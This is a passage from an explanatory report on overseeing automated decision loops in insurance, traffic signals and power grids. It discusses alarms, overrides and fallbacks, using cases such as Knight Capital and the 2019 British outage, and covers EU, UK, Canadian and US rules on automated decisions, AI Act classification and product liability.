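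Someone who manipulates a sensor will probably keep its readings plausible, so checks on that sensor alone may not catch the manipulation. The best signal is disagreement with a source that person doesn't control, such as a camera beside a road detector or a neighbour's flood sensor. The alarm should trigger when the two readings differ by more than the devices' combined margin of error. For two flood sensors at the same height, each accurate to one centimetre, that is two centimetres. A false alarm delays an honest household's payment, so the insurer should set a deadline for the investigation. A calibration change without a matching work order should also trigger an alarm, which usually takes only a phone call to clear up.

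### Who receives the results

Naveed and colleagues found that software already does much of the detecting and alerting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. An alarm is therefore useful only if a named person has the time and authority to act on it. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight among people who step in while the system is running, people who redesign or retrain it, and people who enforce legal and contractual duties. When a detector fails, the control room should get an alert within minutes. Drift alarms and sampled errors should go to whoever can change the thresholds or the model. Error rates by group should also go to someone outside that team whose bonus doesn't depend on the loop's speed or savings.

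DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public description from December 2025, names the head of the department's risk and intelligence service as the responsible owner. It also lists a significant fall in performance and disparities in a fairness assessment as reasons to retrain the model. It doesn't say how large a fall counts as significant, so outsiders can't tell whether DWP has kept to its own rule. Some of the results are public, because in July 2026 the department sent Parliament an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the Public Accounts Committee released in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026).

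Publication also lets other people find errors that the operator missed. The U.S. Department of Labor has published its unemployment samples by state every year since 1988, and O'Rourke needed only those files to find the group with the 56% error rate.

Whoever receives an error found by sampling should correct that decision and then search the log for similar ones. If an insurer finds that its software missed a broken parking sensor behind one bumper, it can look up every claim for that car model paid by the same software version and offer those drivers the difference.

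## Stopping a loop and falling back safely

An insurer whose software missed a broken parking sensor can correct those payments while the software keeps running. If the software is underpaying every claim, or a signal controller has stopped giving pedestrians a green light, somebody may have to stop it. This is an override, which replaces the loop's decision or suspends the loop. A fallback then takes over, meaning a simpler mode of operation that engineers have tested in advance. Staff can use an override under pressure only if they already know:

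- who may stop the loop, by job title, at any hour
- what triggers the stop
- which fallback takes over
- how long the stop may last before someone has to renew it
- what has to be true before the loop restarts

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital had almost none of this in place. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes the failure. Knight's software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new orders carried a marker that switched this function on. The function should have stopped trading once an order was filled, but engineers had moved the code that counted the shares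 in 2005 and never retested it.

So the eighth server kept trading. In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

An internal system sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff noticed large positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not trigger an automatic stop, and the monitoring screen did not display it. The positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second.

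Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the fault while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then made the same error as the eighth. Reverting to the previous version is often a sensible fallback, but nobody had tested the old code with the new orders.

Trading firms use kill functions, which automatically stop a program from sending orders. The SEC's order against Knight mentions automatic shutdown only for certain strategies of one trading group. A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a system traded on leftover test data, and it had fixed that system without checking the others. The SEC fined Knight $12 million and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

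### When stopping does the damage

Stopping a trading program from sending orders does limited harm, as does stopping a factory machine. Even so, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) treats normal, operational and emergency stops of machines separately. An operational stop can leave the power on, which matters if the machine is holding something heavy. Releasing an emergency-stop button should not restart the machine. Someone has to restart it separately, after checking that it is safe.

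Stopping is riskier when people depend on the system. On 9 August 2019, after lightning struck a British power line, several generators disconnected almost at once. The grid's frequency, normally 50 hertz, stayed below 49 hertz for about 33 seconds. The Office of Rail and Road's *Report following railway power disruption on 9th August 2019* (2020) describes how 29 trains of two related types shut down within a fifth of a second, as their software required. Drivers restarted seven, but the other 22 needed a technician with a laptop, and there were too few technicians. The frequency was back to normal within five minutes, but passengers still had to leave 30 trains, including some trapped behind others.

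The manufacturer, Siemens, had a good reason for requiring a technician, because the earlier software let a driver clear a shutdown without knowing its cause and send power back into a damaged component. But that kind of fault affects one train, while a drop in frequency affects every train at once and is over when the frequency recovers. Siemens told the regulator that the equipment was originally designed to stop below 49 Hz and restart by itself above 49.5 Hz, with a gap like a thermostat's.

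The same drop in frequency shut down an oil refinery. It stopped safely but took several weeks to resume full operation, according to the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020).

Driverless cars had a similar problem in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic signals across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in a day. So many requests arrived together that staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, noted that some cars were blocking others. In Fortune (2025), the safety researcher Philip Koopman called the incident an "operational management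 failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. Waymo eventually had the cars park and returned them to its depots in waves.

Stopping and asking for help is reasonable for one train or car. Designers also need to work out what happens if every unit does it in the same minute, and how many staff it would take to get them all moving again.

Switching off all 67 speed-limit signs near Nashville during rush hour would leave drivers without warning of queues. The older program with hand-written rules would be a much better fallback than blank signs.

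### Cutting power by a preset plan

The British grid also has an automatic stop. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation, and if it falls too far, the whole grid can collapse. Local network companies therefore install relays that disconnect customers in nine stages as the frequency drops from 48.8 to 47.8 Hz. The Energy Emergencies Executive Committee reports that in 2019 the first stage disconnected over a million customers, who made up about 4% of demand. This helped to halt the fall, and all of them had power again within 45 minutes.

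Nobody could have chosen which customers to disconnect in the few seconds available. Sharma and Pursiainen add that people under the stress of a crisis take in less information and make more mistakes, which is another reason to make such decisions beforehand.

The plan still had faults. The grid's rules did not require network companies to spare hospitals, and the relays cut off two, which switched to backup power. In Scotland, a wrong setting disconnected customers at 48.8 Hz instead of 48.5 Hz. The relays probably also disconnected many small generators on the same lines. In simulations, this removed about 550 megawatts of generation, compared with about 900 megawatts of disconnected demand, so the disconnections may have removed much of the supply they were meant to preserve.

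Such faults are a reason to keep retesting. The North American standard in NERC's *Joint Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2020) requires planners to design for a shortfall of up to 25% of demand and to repeat the simulations at least every five years. If part of the grid splits off and its frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, planners have a year to assess how well the relays worked.

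A preset plan can also be the wrong response. On 28 April 2025, automatic load shedding began disconnecting customers in Spain and Portugal but could not prevent a blackout, because the problem was excess voltage (Modern Power Systems, *Six months after the Iberian blackout*). ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, lists gaps in voltage control among many interacting causes. Disconnecting customers makes up for missing generation but does not lower the voltage. Fallback instructions should therefore name the faults the fallback is meant for and those it could make worse.

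### The Right-to-Override proposal

Load shedding protects the grid as a whole. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes ways to stop a city's automated loops, including when the equipment works but some residents are treated badly.

| Stop | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or to the system's integrity | 4 hours |
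| Municipal pause | An official designated by the city | Equity, accessibility or service quality crosses a set threshold | 72 hours |
| Civic board hold | A standing board that includes community representatives | Harm that is material, persistent or systemic | 30 days |

Any resident may request an override, but only the official can order a pause and only the civic board can impose a hold. Every override requires a public notice, a log and a report afterwards. A hold also requires a plan to reduce the harm.

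Mushkani measures unequal treatment with a disparity ratio:

*D* = (average harm to the group ÷ its average baseline) ÷ (average harm to everyone else ÷ their average baseline)

In a power shortage, the harm is the electricity customers don't get, and the baseline is their demand. If 6% of demand goes unmet for customers with medical needs and 3% for everyone else, *D* is 2. Mushkani suggests 1.2 as an example threshold. The other example triggers are a predicted rate of one hazard per 10,000 hours and 30 minutes of lost accessibility in a day. Each city would set its own values, including one for service quality.

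Officials and boards could choose only fallbacks that engineers had already validated:

| Field | Fallback |
|---|---|
| Power | Rotate the cuts between areas, with a cap on disparity. Keep clinics and lifts supplied. Dispatch power by fixed rules that allow for the loss of any one component, without machine learning. |
| Buildings | Keep occupied rooms at 20–24°C, with carbon dioxide below 1,000 parts per million and minimum ventilation. Do not lower the heating at night while older people or other protected users are present. |
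| Traffic | Use fixed timings with a pedestrian green in every cycle and at most 60 seconds of red for pedestrians. Give buses priority on chosen routes. |

Mushkani offers a proof that if the power fallback keeps *D* within the cap at every step, *D* for the whole period will also be within it. The result doesn't hold when the groups use electricity at different times. Suppose protected customers need 60 MWh in the evening and 40 at night, while the others need 40 and 60. The grid halves everyone's supply in the evening and cuts nothing at night, so *D* is 1 during the cut. But over both periods, protected customers lose 30% of their demand and the others lose 20%, so *D* is 1.5. A city that used this measure would have to calculate it over the whole period as well as at each step.

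### Three simulations and their baselines

Mushkani tested the fallbacks on invented data for a power shortage, a community centre on a cold day and a grid of 16 junctions.

| Measure | Without override | With override | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in lost electricity | 5.61 | 0.69 | Other customers lose 62.3 MWh instead of 26.8 |
| Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 | 77 kWh, or 1.1% more energy |
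| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 seconds | 55.9 seconds | Mean vehicle delay rises by 6.0 seconds, to 54.2 |

Buses also kept more regular intervals in the traffic simulation. The size of each benefit depends heavily on Mushkani's choice of baseline. In the power shortage, the baseline controller used cost weights that put protected customers at a disadvantage, which left a large disparity to correct. Both runs cut the same total amount of electricity by design, so comparing them could not show any loss of efficiency. With the override, the share of demand cut was about 1.45 times as large for other customers as for protected customers. That may be right if the protected customers rely on medical equipment, but the cap would not prevent a much larger imbalance in their favor.

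The community centre's baseline schedule turned the heating down at 8 p.m., although older people stayed until 10. Correcting the schedule would have produced the same benefit without an override.

The baseline traffic controller aimed to move as many vehicles as possible, so a city that already limits pedestrians' waits, as Eindhoven does, would probably gain less. The average pedestrian wait fell by 48.2 seconds, so the fallback reduces total waiting if there are fewer than about eight vehicles for each pedestrian. The simulated average wait of 54.6 seconds is higher than expected, because people who arrive at random moments should wait less than 30 seconds on average if a crossing is never red for more than 60 seconds. Perhaps the fallback ran for only part of the time, or each trip included several crossings.

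All three benefits come from the fallbacks' rules, and a city could build most of those rules into the normal controller. The simulations suggest that a decent fallback can work without major drawbacks. They provide no evidence that a civic board would use its power quickly or wisely, because they did not include residents making requests, officials judging them or a board voting.

### Who should be able to stop a city's loop

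The best argument for giving residents some power is that operators may not measure the harm or may have reasons to tolerate it. In Omaha, complaints did not reveal the slower evening journeys, and in Brussels no organisation for pedestrians or cyclists appeared among those who negotiated the signal timings. Operators can ignore a letter of complaint more easily than a board with the power to suspend a controller.

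California already gives outside officials a similar power over private fleets. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless cars. Companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes of the officials' message. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026). However, only officials can use this power, and only for public safety.

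A board is too slow to handle urgent faults. Even if Knight had had a board that could meet within an hour, it would have met too late. A board is better suited to harm that builds up over weeks, such as long waits at a crossing. But if it meets monthly, a 72-hour municipal pause will usually end before the next meeting. The city would need to let the board meet at short notice or let the official extend the pause until the board meets.

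Organised groups could also capture the board. Residents with free time and good lawyers might win a hold that sends traffic past the homes of people who work shifts. Mushkani acknowledges the risk of "strategic overrides" but leaves the safeguards to be designed. A city could require the board to set its thresholds before any dispute, publish the expected effect on neighbouring streets, and renew a hold only if there is new evidence. Organised interests already influence signal timings in private, so a board that votes in public might still be an improvement.

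Board members can choose between fallbacks that engineers have tested without knowing how to time a junction. The engineers' skills are more at risk, because engineers may run the fixed plans only during a stop. The plans also go out of date if nobody maintains them. Running the fallback on one ordinary day a month would keep the engineers in practice and the plans up to date, and would give the city a regular comparison with the adaptive controller.

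On balance, a city has good reason to try using a civic board to deal with slow, measurable harm, as long as automatic triggers and duty engineers handle anything urgent. The proposal has not had a field trial, so the city should start with one loop and publish how long each request takes.

### Restarting a city's signals

A fixed plan is a better response to unfair waits than the flashing mode that a conflict monitor triggers, because pedestrians get no green in flashing mode. Engineers should switch neighbouring junctions together if their timings depend on each other.

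Measurements taken during the fallback don't show whether the original controller is fixed. In Mushkani's simulation, the fallback brought the median wait down to 55.9 seconds, just below the 60-second trigger. If a program restarted the adaptive controller as soon as the wait fell below 60 seconds, the wait would rise back towards 90 seconds and trigger another stop. The trains' original design had a gap between its two thresholds, but a gap alone would not help here, because the wait depends on which controller is running. Engineers should find and correct the cause, run the new version in shadow, and then restart it at a few junctions where they can measure real waits.

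Mushkani limits how long each stop can last but does not specify what happens when the time runs out. An automatic restart could bring back a faulty controller, while an indefinite stop could become permanent without anyone choosing it. When the period ends, the fallback should stay on, and a named senior official should have to either approve the restart or publish reasons for extending the stop.

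### Pausing claims payments without stranding claimants

Suppose the insurer whose software pays 380 of every 1,000 claims receives 1,000 claims a week. Staff normally handle the other 620 and can handle at most 700. If the insurer switches the software off for two weeks, 600 claims pile up. After the restart, staff have time for 80 extra claims a week, so clearing the backlog takes seven and a half weeks.

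The insurer can avoid most of the hardship by paying an advance during the pause. It could use a fixed rule to pay €200, or the amount claimed if that is less, on any claim below €500 with an active policy and no fraud warning. For 380 claims, that costs at most €76,000 a week, most of which the insurer owes anyway. It loses about €1,500 if 2% of the claims are invalid, and €7,600 if 10% are. Staff can settle the rest of these claims later and deal first with people who have no heating or nowhere to sleep.

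What to pause depends on the fault:

- If the software offers too little, the insurer can keep paying, tell claimants that the money is a part payment, and add the rest later.
- If it pays too much or misses fraud, the insurer can lower the payment limit or switch to advances.
- If it refuses claims or demands money back, the insurer should stop those actions at once and keep other payments going. In Michigan, that would have meant no new fraud findings and no debt collection while benefits continued.
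- If people live on regular payments, such as income during an illness, these should continue at the last amount that a person checked.

Knight's losses are a reason to connect a spending limit directly to the payment software, so that the limit takes effect before anyone has diagnosed the fault. But a storm can also cause a sudden rise in payments, just when customers most need the money. So when the software reaches the limit, it should switch to advances, which have their own weekly cap, and alert a manager authorized to raise either limit.

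Before restarting, the insurer should run the repaired software on recent claims and have staff check a random sample of the results. It should do the same before going back to an older version, which may not include this year's policy terms or repair prices. It can then restart with a low payment limit and raise it as the checks find no problems. In the meantime, each claimant needs a message that gives the amount of the advance, the date by which a person will decide the rest of the claim, and a staffed phone number.

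## Legal duties, appeals and liability

If software alone refuses an insurance claim, EU data protection law can require the insurer to provide human review. Someone who waits too long at a red light has no comparable right. Anyone responsible for an automated decision loop therefore needs to know whether the law covers its decisions, what they must do before using it, what people can demand afterwards and who is liable for any harm.

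### Decisions that data protection law covers

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when an organisation makes a decision about a person solely by automated processing of personal data, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on that person. The organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. An insurer that uses health data in such a decision must have the person's explicit consent or rely on a law that allows the processing for a substantial public interest, even if the decision is necessary for a contract.

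The word "solely" leaves open the loophole that Green described, in which an employee approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed it on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a loan to someone with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

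The judgment could affect firms that sell fraud scores to insurers. If handlers refuse nearly every claim above a certain score, the scoring firm may legally be the one making the decision. The court did not specify what percentage of decisions must follow the score for this to apply, so an insurer's log of how often handlers depart from it would be important evidence.

A refused claim fits Article 22 well because the software uses the claimant's data and the claimant loses money that a contract may entitle them to. A €40,000 refusal is clearly significant, although a €60 deduction may not be.

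Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, hardly applies to a long red light. The signal applies to everyone at the stop line, a road detector registers vehicles without identifying anyone, and each person waits only a short time, although one could argue that the light has a legal effect because crossing on red is an offence. Lights that receive data from phones do process personal data, so other parts of the GDPR apply to them, but the wait is still short. Whether Article 22 covers heating depends on how much the tenant is affected. Software that uses a tenant's temperature readings and lets the flat cool by one degree probably doesn't affect the tenant significantly, but it might if the flat cools to 14°C and the tenant is frail.

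### Britain's looser rule

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in British law with new articles that took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations can now base most significant automated decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including their own legitimate interests. Previously they needed a contract, a specific law or consent. They must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter conditions still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data.

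The new wording counts a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", so a routine signature shouldn't be enough to avoid the safeguards. Ministers can further specify what counts as meaningful. British courts may consider the SCHUFA judgment but don't have to follow it, because the Court of Justice issued it after Britain left the EU.

This change makes it easier for a British insurer to use software to refuse a phone claim, though a claim that depends on medical records still needs more care. It also makes claimants rely more on safeguards that apply after the decision. That is reasonable if people use their right to contest a refusal, but few refusals in Medicare Advantage led to an appeal.

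The EU may also loosen its rule. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Organisations should check the proposal's progress before designing a system around the current text.

### What the AI Act counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, and most of its duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists high-risk uses, including AI used as "safety components" in running road traffic or in supplying heat, electricity, gas or water. It also lists AI for "risk assessment and pricing" of individuals in life and health insurance, and AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits.

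In May 2026 the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explained how to read these entries. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, but regulators will probably follow them. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the planned date for the final version.

| System | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason in the draft guidelines |
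|---|---|---|
| Lights that adjust themselves to live traffic | Yes, if the country has designated the road authority a "critical entity" | They control the signals directly |
| Software that only analyses traffic flow | No | It doesn't trigger changes to the signals |
| Control of a district heating network | Only if it has a safety function and the supplier is a critical entity | The heating entry covers district heating and cooling |
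| Heating in one landlord's building | No, as long as the landlord doesn't run a heat network | It isn't district heating |
| Remote control of thousands of heat pumps | Possibly, on the same two conditions | Demand response counts as part of electricity supply |
| Car and home insurance claims | No | The entry covers only life and health insurance |
| Private health insurance claims | Generally no | Settling a claim is neither risk assessment nor pricing |

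Each country designates critical entities under a separate directive on essential services. The guidelines don't require an authority to tell suppliers that it has been designated, so a pedestrian may be unable to find out whether the high-risk duties apply to a particular crossing.

It is also debatable whether a signal controller is a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, excludes systems used solely for performance optimisation or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A controller that minimises delay optimises performance, but the Commission argues that a failure could cause collisions or block an ambulance. Under the Commission's draft, assessors should also consider whether an independent backup would prevent the harm. A conflict monitor is such a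 backup against conflicting green signals, but it would not keep an ambulance from being blocked. The Commission's explicit traffic-light example is the safer guide for now, although the Commission wrote it before the amended definition became law.

The Commission's exclusion for health insurance claims software follows from the wording, because pricing software estimates what might happen to a person, while claims software evaluates something that has already happened. Still, it is odd that software that sets a premium €5 too high counts as high-risk when software that rejects a claim for a €40,000 operation doesn't. An insurer loses the exclusion if its claims software also uses the claim to cancel the policy or change its terms, because the software is then assessing risk. Splitting the work between linked modules doesn't preserve the exclusion, because under the guidelines, modules are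 assessed together when their combined output influences the decision.

Public bodies have less freedom to automate decisions. A public agency in the EU that used software like Michigan's to stop unemployment benefits and reclaim money would be using a high-risk system under the EU AI Act.

Under the draft, human involvement has no effect on whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider can exempt a listed system that does only narrow procedural or preparatory work and doesn't profile people, but adding an approval step isn't enough to exempt it. By contrast, Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't cover decisions that receive meaningful human review. An organisation that adds reviewers to avoid Article 22 may therefore still have to comply with the other law.

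### One kind of traffic light, three labels

Dutch authorities have already had to classify their traffic lights, because they publish them in the national Algorithm Register. Each authority picks one of three labels: "high-risk AI system", which follows the AI Act; "impactful algorithm", for other algorithms with notable consequences for people; or "other algorithms", for the rest.

Oss chose the lowest label in the Algorithm Register, but other entries with the same introductory text have the highest. Velsen labels its traffic lights impactful in its entry, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, although it expects them to have a low impact. The province of North Brabant's entry, *intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI)*, also has the lowest label.

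| Entry | Last changed | Label | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oss | September 2025 | Other algorithms | Blank |
| Same introduction as Oss | November 2024 | High-risk AI system | Data protection assessment |
| Same introduction as Oss, still in development | June 2025 | High-risk AI system | Blank |
| Velsen | April 2025 | Impactful algorithms | Blank |
| Almost the same introduction as Velsen | April 2025 | High-risk AI system | Data protection assessment |
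| North Brabant | July 2024 | Other algorithms | Blank |
| Lights around the Westfields area | June 2024 | Impactful algorithms | None carried out |

Some of these differences could be justified, because one authority may be a critical entity and another not, or they may use different technology. A controller that follows only rules written by people isn't AI under the Act, but one that doesn't learn can still count as AI, because the Digital Omnibus lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among the types of AI. By that standard, a scheduler that works like Surtrac could be an AI system, unlike a fixed timetable.

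However, the entries don't give these reasons, and most predate the Commission's draft. The Westfields entry in the Algorithm Register, *Intelligent traffic control installation (iVRI) and/or -VRI-ready*, first describes the algorithm's impact as low but is filed under impactful algorithms. North Brabant uses one label for all its junctions, although suppliers develop a separate algorithm for each, with hundreds of adjustable parameters.

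The labels may affect how carefully authorities check their systems. In this small group, only entries labelled high-risk report a data protection assessment. Alternatively, the more careful authorities may have both done the assessment and chosen the stricter label. Each entry should state whether the controller is AI, whether its failure could injure someone and why the authority chose the label. The authority could provide this information without revealing whether it is a critical entity.

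### Duties before a loop goes live

A road authority that uses personal data needs to know where the data go. In March 2024 the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the infrastructure minister about intelligent traffic lights. Its letter, *Opvolging eerdere brief over VerkeersRegelInstallaties en mogelijke verwerking van persoonsgegevens* (2024), reports that one municipality had been careless and couldn't properly explain why it needed the data, which data it collected, who processed them or who was legally responsible. The regulator strongly suspected that other places had the same problem, and had already warned the minister's predecessor in 2021.

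Apps that communicate with the traffic lights can record a whole journey, including the date, time and speed. Someone who leaves the same street every morning and parks at the same office could be identified from those records even without a name. The regulator asked the minister to check the whole chain, from car and app makers to road authorities. It added that a data protection impact assessment may be compulsory, and that authorities must revise it when the technology or standards change. The regulator did not ban the lights or impose a fine in its letter.

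The entry for Oss describes the messages from road users as anonymised and impossible to trace to a person, but later labels the data from phones and on-board computers as potentially traceable. If the second description is right, the GDPR applies, and the municipality needs a legal basis for using the data, must collect no more than necessary, and must tell road users what happens to the data.

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. The Omnibus has been in force since 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

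| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III system first sold or used from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older Annex III system | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Older system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if the design stays the same |
| AI safety component in a regulated product such as a lift | From 2 August 2028, with similar exceptions for older systems |

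A city that installs high-risk traffic lights in 2026 therefore has until August 2030 to comply, unless it changes their design significantly after December 2027. A private health insurer could keep using an old pricing model indefinitely if it never changes the design. New units of an older model also qualify for the exception. The exception saves buyers from replacing working equipment, but it gives suppliers a reason to sell before the deadline and put off improvements. The amendment doesn't specify whether a controller that retrains itself every night counts as changing its design.

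Once the duties apply, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* requires a provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. These people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

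These duties generally require people to supervise the system but not to review each decision, so a controller that acts every few seconds can comply. Their treatment of automation bias is weak. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of it, but awareness alone probably won't achieve much, because workers in the emissions experiment missed most rule-based errors even with the rules in front of them. A buyer should ask how many planted errors the overseers catch.

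Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that this duty doesn't extend to critical infrastructure. A high-risk traffic light system has to meet safety requirements, but this rule doesn't require anyone to assess whether it makes wheelchair users wait longer.

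The Digital Omnibus makes one kind of fairness check easier. Since July, organisations that use any AI system may, in exceptional cases, process sensitive data such as ethnicity or health to look for bias. They may do so only if the check is strictly necessary and other data would not suffice, and they must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. The amendment specifically mentions systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, such as fraud software that an insurer trains on its own past investigations. The check is optional, so an insurer can avoid finding out whether its system is biased.

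### Public-sector rules in Canada and the United States

Canada has regulated its federal departments' automated decisions since 2019, whether or not the software uses AI. Under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a system and publish the result. The department's answers determine which of four impact levels the system falls under, from brief, reversible effects to permanent ones. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Departments must also give notice, explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

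Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making grades systems by how serious and reversible the effects of their decisions are. This suits claims and benefits better than the EU AI Act's list of purposes, because the same kind of software can move up a level when its decisions become more serious. But the directive doesn't bind cities, provinces or private insurers, so it doesn't cover a Toronto traffic light or a home insurance claim.

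In the United States, the White House budget office told federal agencies in April 2025 to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI within a year or stop using it, though agencies can grant waivers. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, trained operators and a way to appeal. Medicare's WISeR pilot may well qualify, because companies use software to sort requests for care on Medicare's behalf. The memorandum doesn't bind Tennessee, which runs the signs on Interstate 24, or private health insurers, whose duties come mostly from the state review laws and federal insurance rules.

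### What people can demand afterwards

A person who wants to contest a decision first needs to know how the organisation reached it. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on what the organisation must explain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a formula nor a description of every computing step would meet this requirement, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result could be enough.

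If the company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides whether the affected person's right to the information outweighs the company's interest in secrecy.

Suppose software refuses a claim for water damage. A useful explanation would be that the policy covers only sudden leaks, that the software classed this leak as gradual because the plumber's report mentions mould, and that it would otherwise have approved the claim. The claimant can then reply that the mould came from an earlier leak and send the invoice for that repair. An explanation such as "Our model considered 140 factors" would give the claimant nothing to answer. The person who reconsiders the claim must be able to consider the invoice and overturn the refusal.

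The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of a decision, even when a person made the decision with the system's help. The European Commission's *Article 86* limits this right to high-risk systems and excludes traffic and heat supply. AlgoSoc points out that the right matters only where the GDPR doesn't already provide it. The article formally applied from August 2026, but the rules that define high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so the right probably won't help anyone before then.

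If a handler seriously reviews a refusal that software recommended, Article 22 doesn't apply. The AI Act's right doesn't apply either, because claims settlement isn't high-risk. The claimant can still request their personal data, use the insurer's complaints procedure, go to an ombudsman where there is one, or sue under the policy. These routes depend more on whether the decision was right than on how the insurer made it.

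Organisations normally have a month to answer a request under the GDPR, which may be tolerable for an insurance claimant but not for a tenant in a cold flat. Someone who waits too long at a crossing has to rely on general rights, such as the right to request the signal settings under freedom of information law or to complain to the council. Equality law may help if the green light is too short for a disabled person to cross.

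### Who pays for an injury

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for countries to write it into national law. Almost every loop now in operation is therefore still covered by the older rules, which date from 1985 and don't mention software.

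Under those older rules, a manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. This defence suits products that stay the same after sale better than a controller that changes every month. The new directive removes the defence if the manufacturer still controls the software and the defect comes from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning when they judge whether it is defective. A person or company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability for the modified product.

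Suppose a city buys a learned signal controller in 2027. In 2028 the supplier sends an update with a fault that sometimes shortens the time pedestrians get to cross a 12-metre road from 14 seconds to eight. A 78-year-old woman who walks one metre per second still has four metres to go when the cars get a green light, and a car hits her. The conflict monitor doesn't react, because the pedestrian light is already red.

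| Party | Why it might have to pay | What the case would depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Software supplier | Defective product | Whether the update shortened the crossing time |
| Maker of the complete signal controller | Defective component in its product | Whether it had built in the supplier's software or agreed to its updates |
| City | Carelessness, or national rules on road authorities | Whether it tested the update and checked its logs for short crossing times |
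| Maintenance contractor | Carelessness, or a substantial modification | Whether it had changed the minimum time or switched off a guard |
| Driver and motor insurer | Road traffic law | Whether national law protects pedestrians regardless of the driver's fault |

The woman could probably get compensation fastest from the driver's insurer. Dutch and German law, for example, make it hard for the motorist's side to avoid paying an injured pedestrian. The insurer could then try to recover the money from the supplier or the city.

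If she sues the supplier, a court can order it to disclose evidence such as the update's code and test results, provided her claim is plausible. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume this if the case is too technical for her to prove and a defect is at least likely. The supplier may challenge the presumption, and a log with the software version and every crossing time would help to settle whether the product was defective. If several parties are liable for the same injury under the directive, she can claim the full amount from any of them. A court may reduce that amount if she started to cross on red.

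The claim against the city is less predictable. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over carelessness with AI but withdrew it in 2025, so the standard of care for a road authority depends on national law. A city that received nightly reports of short crossing times and ignored them would have a weak defence almost anywhere.

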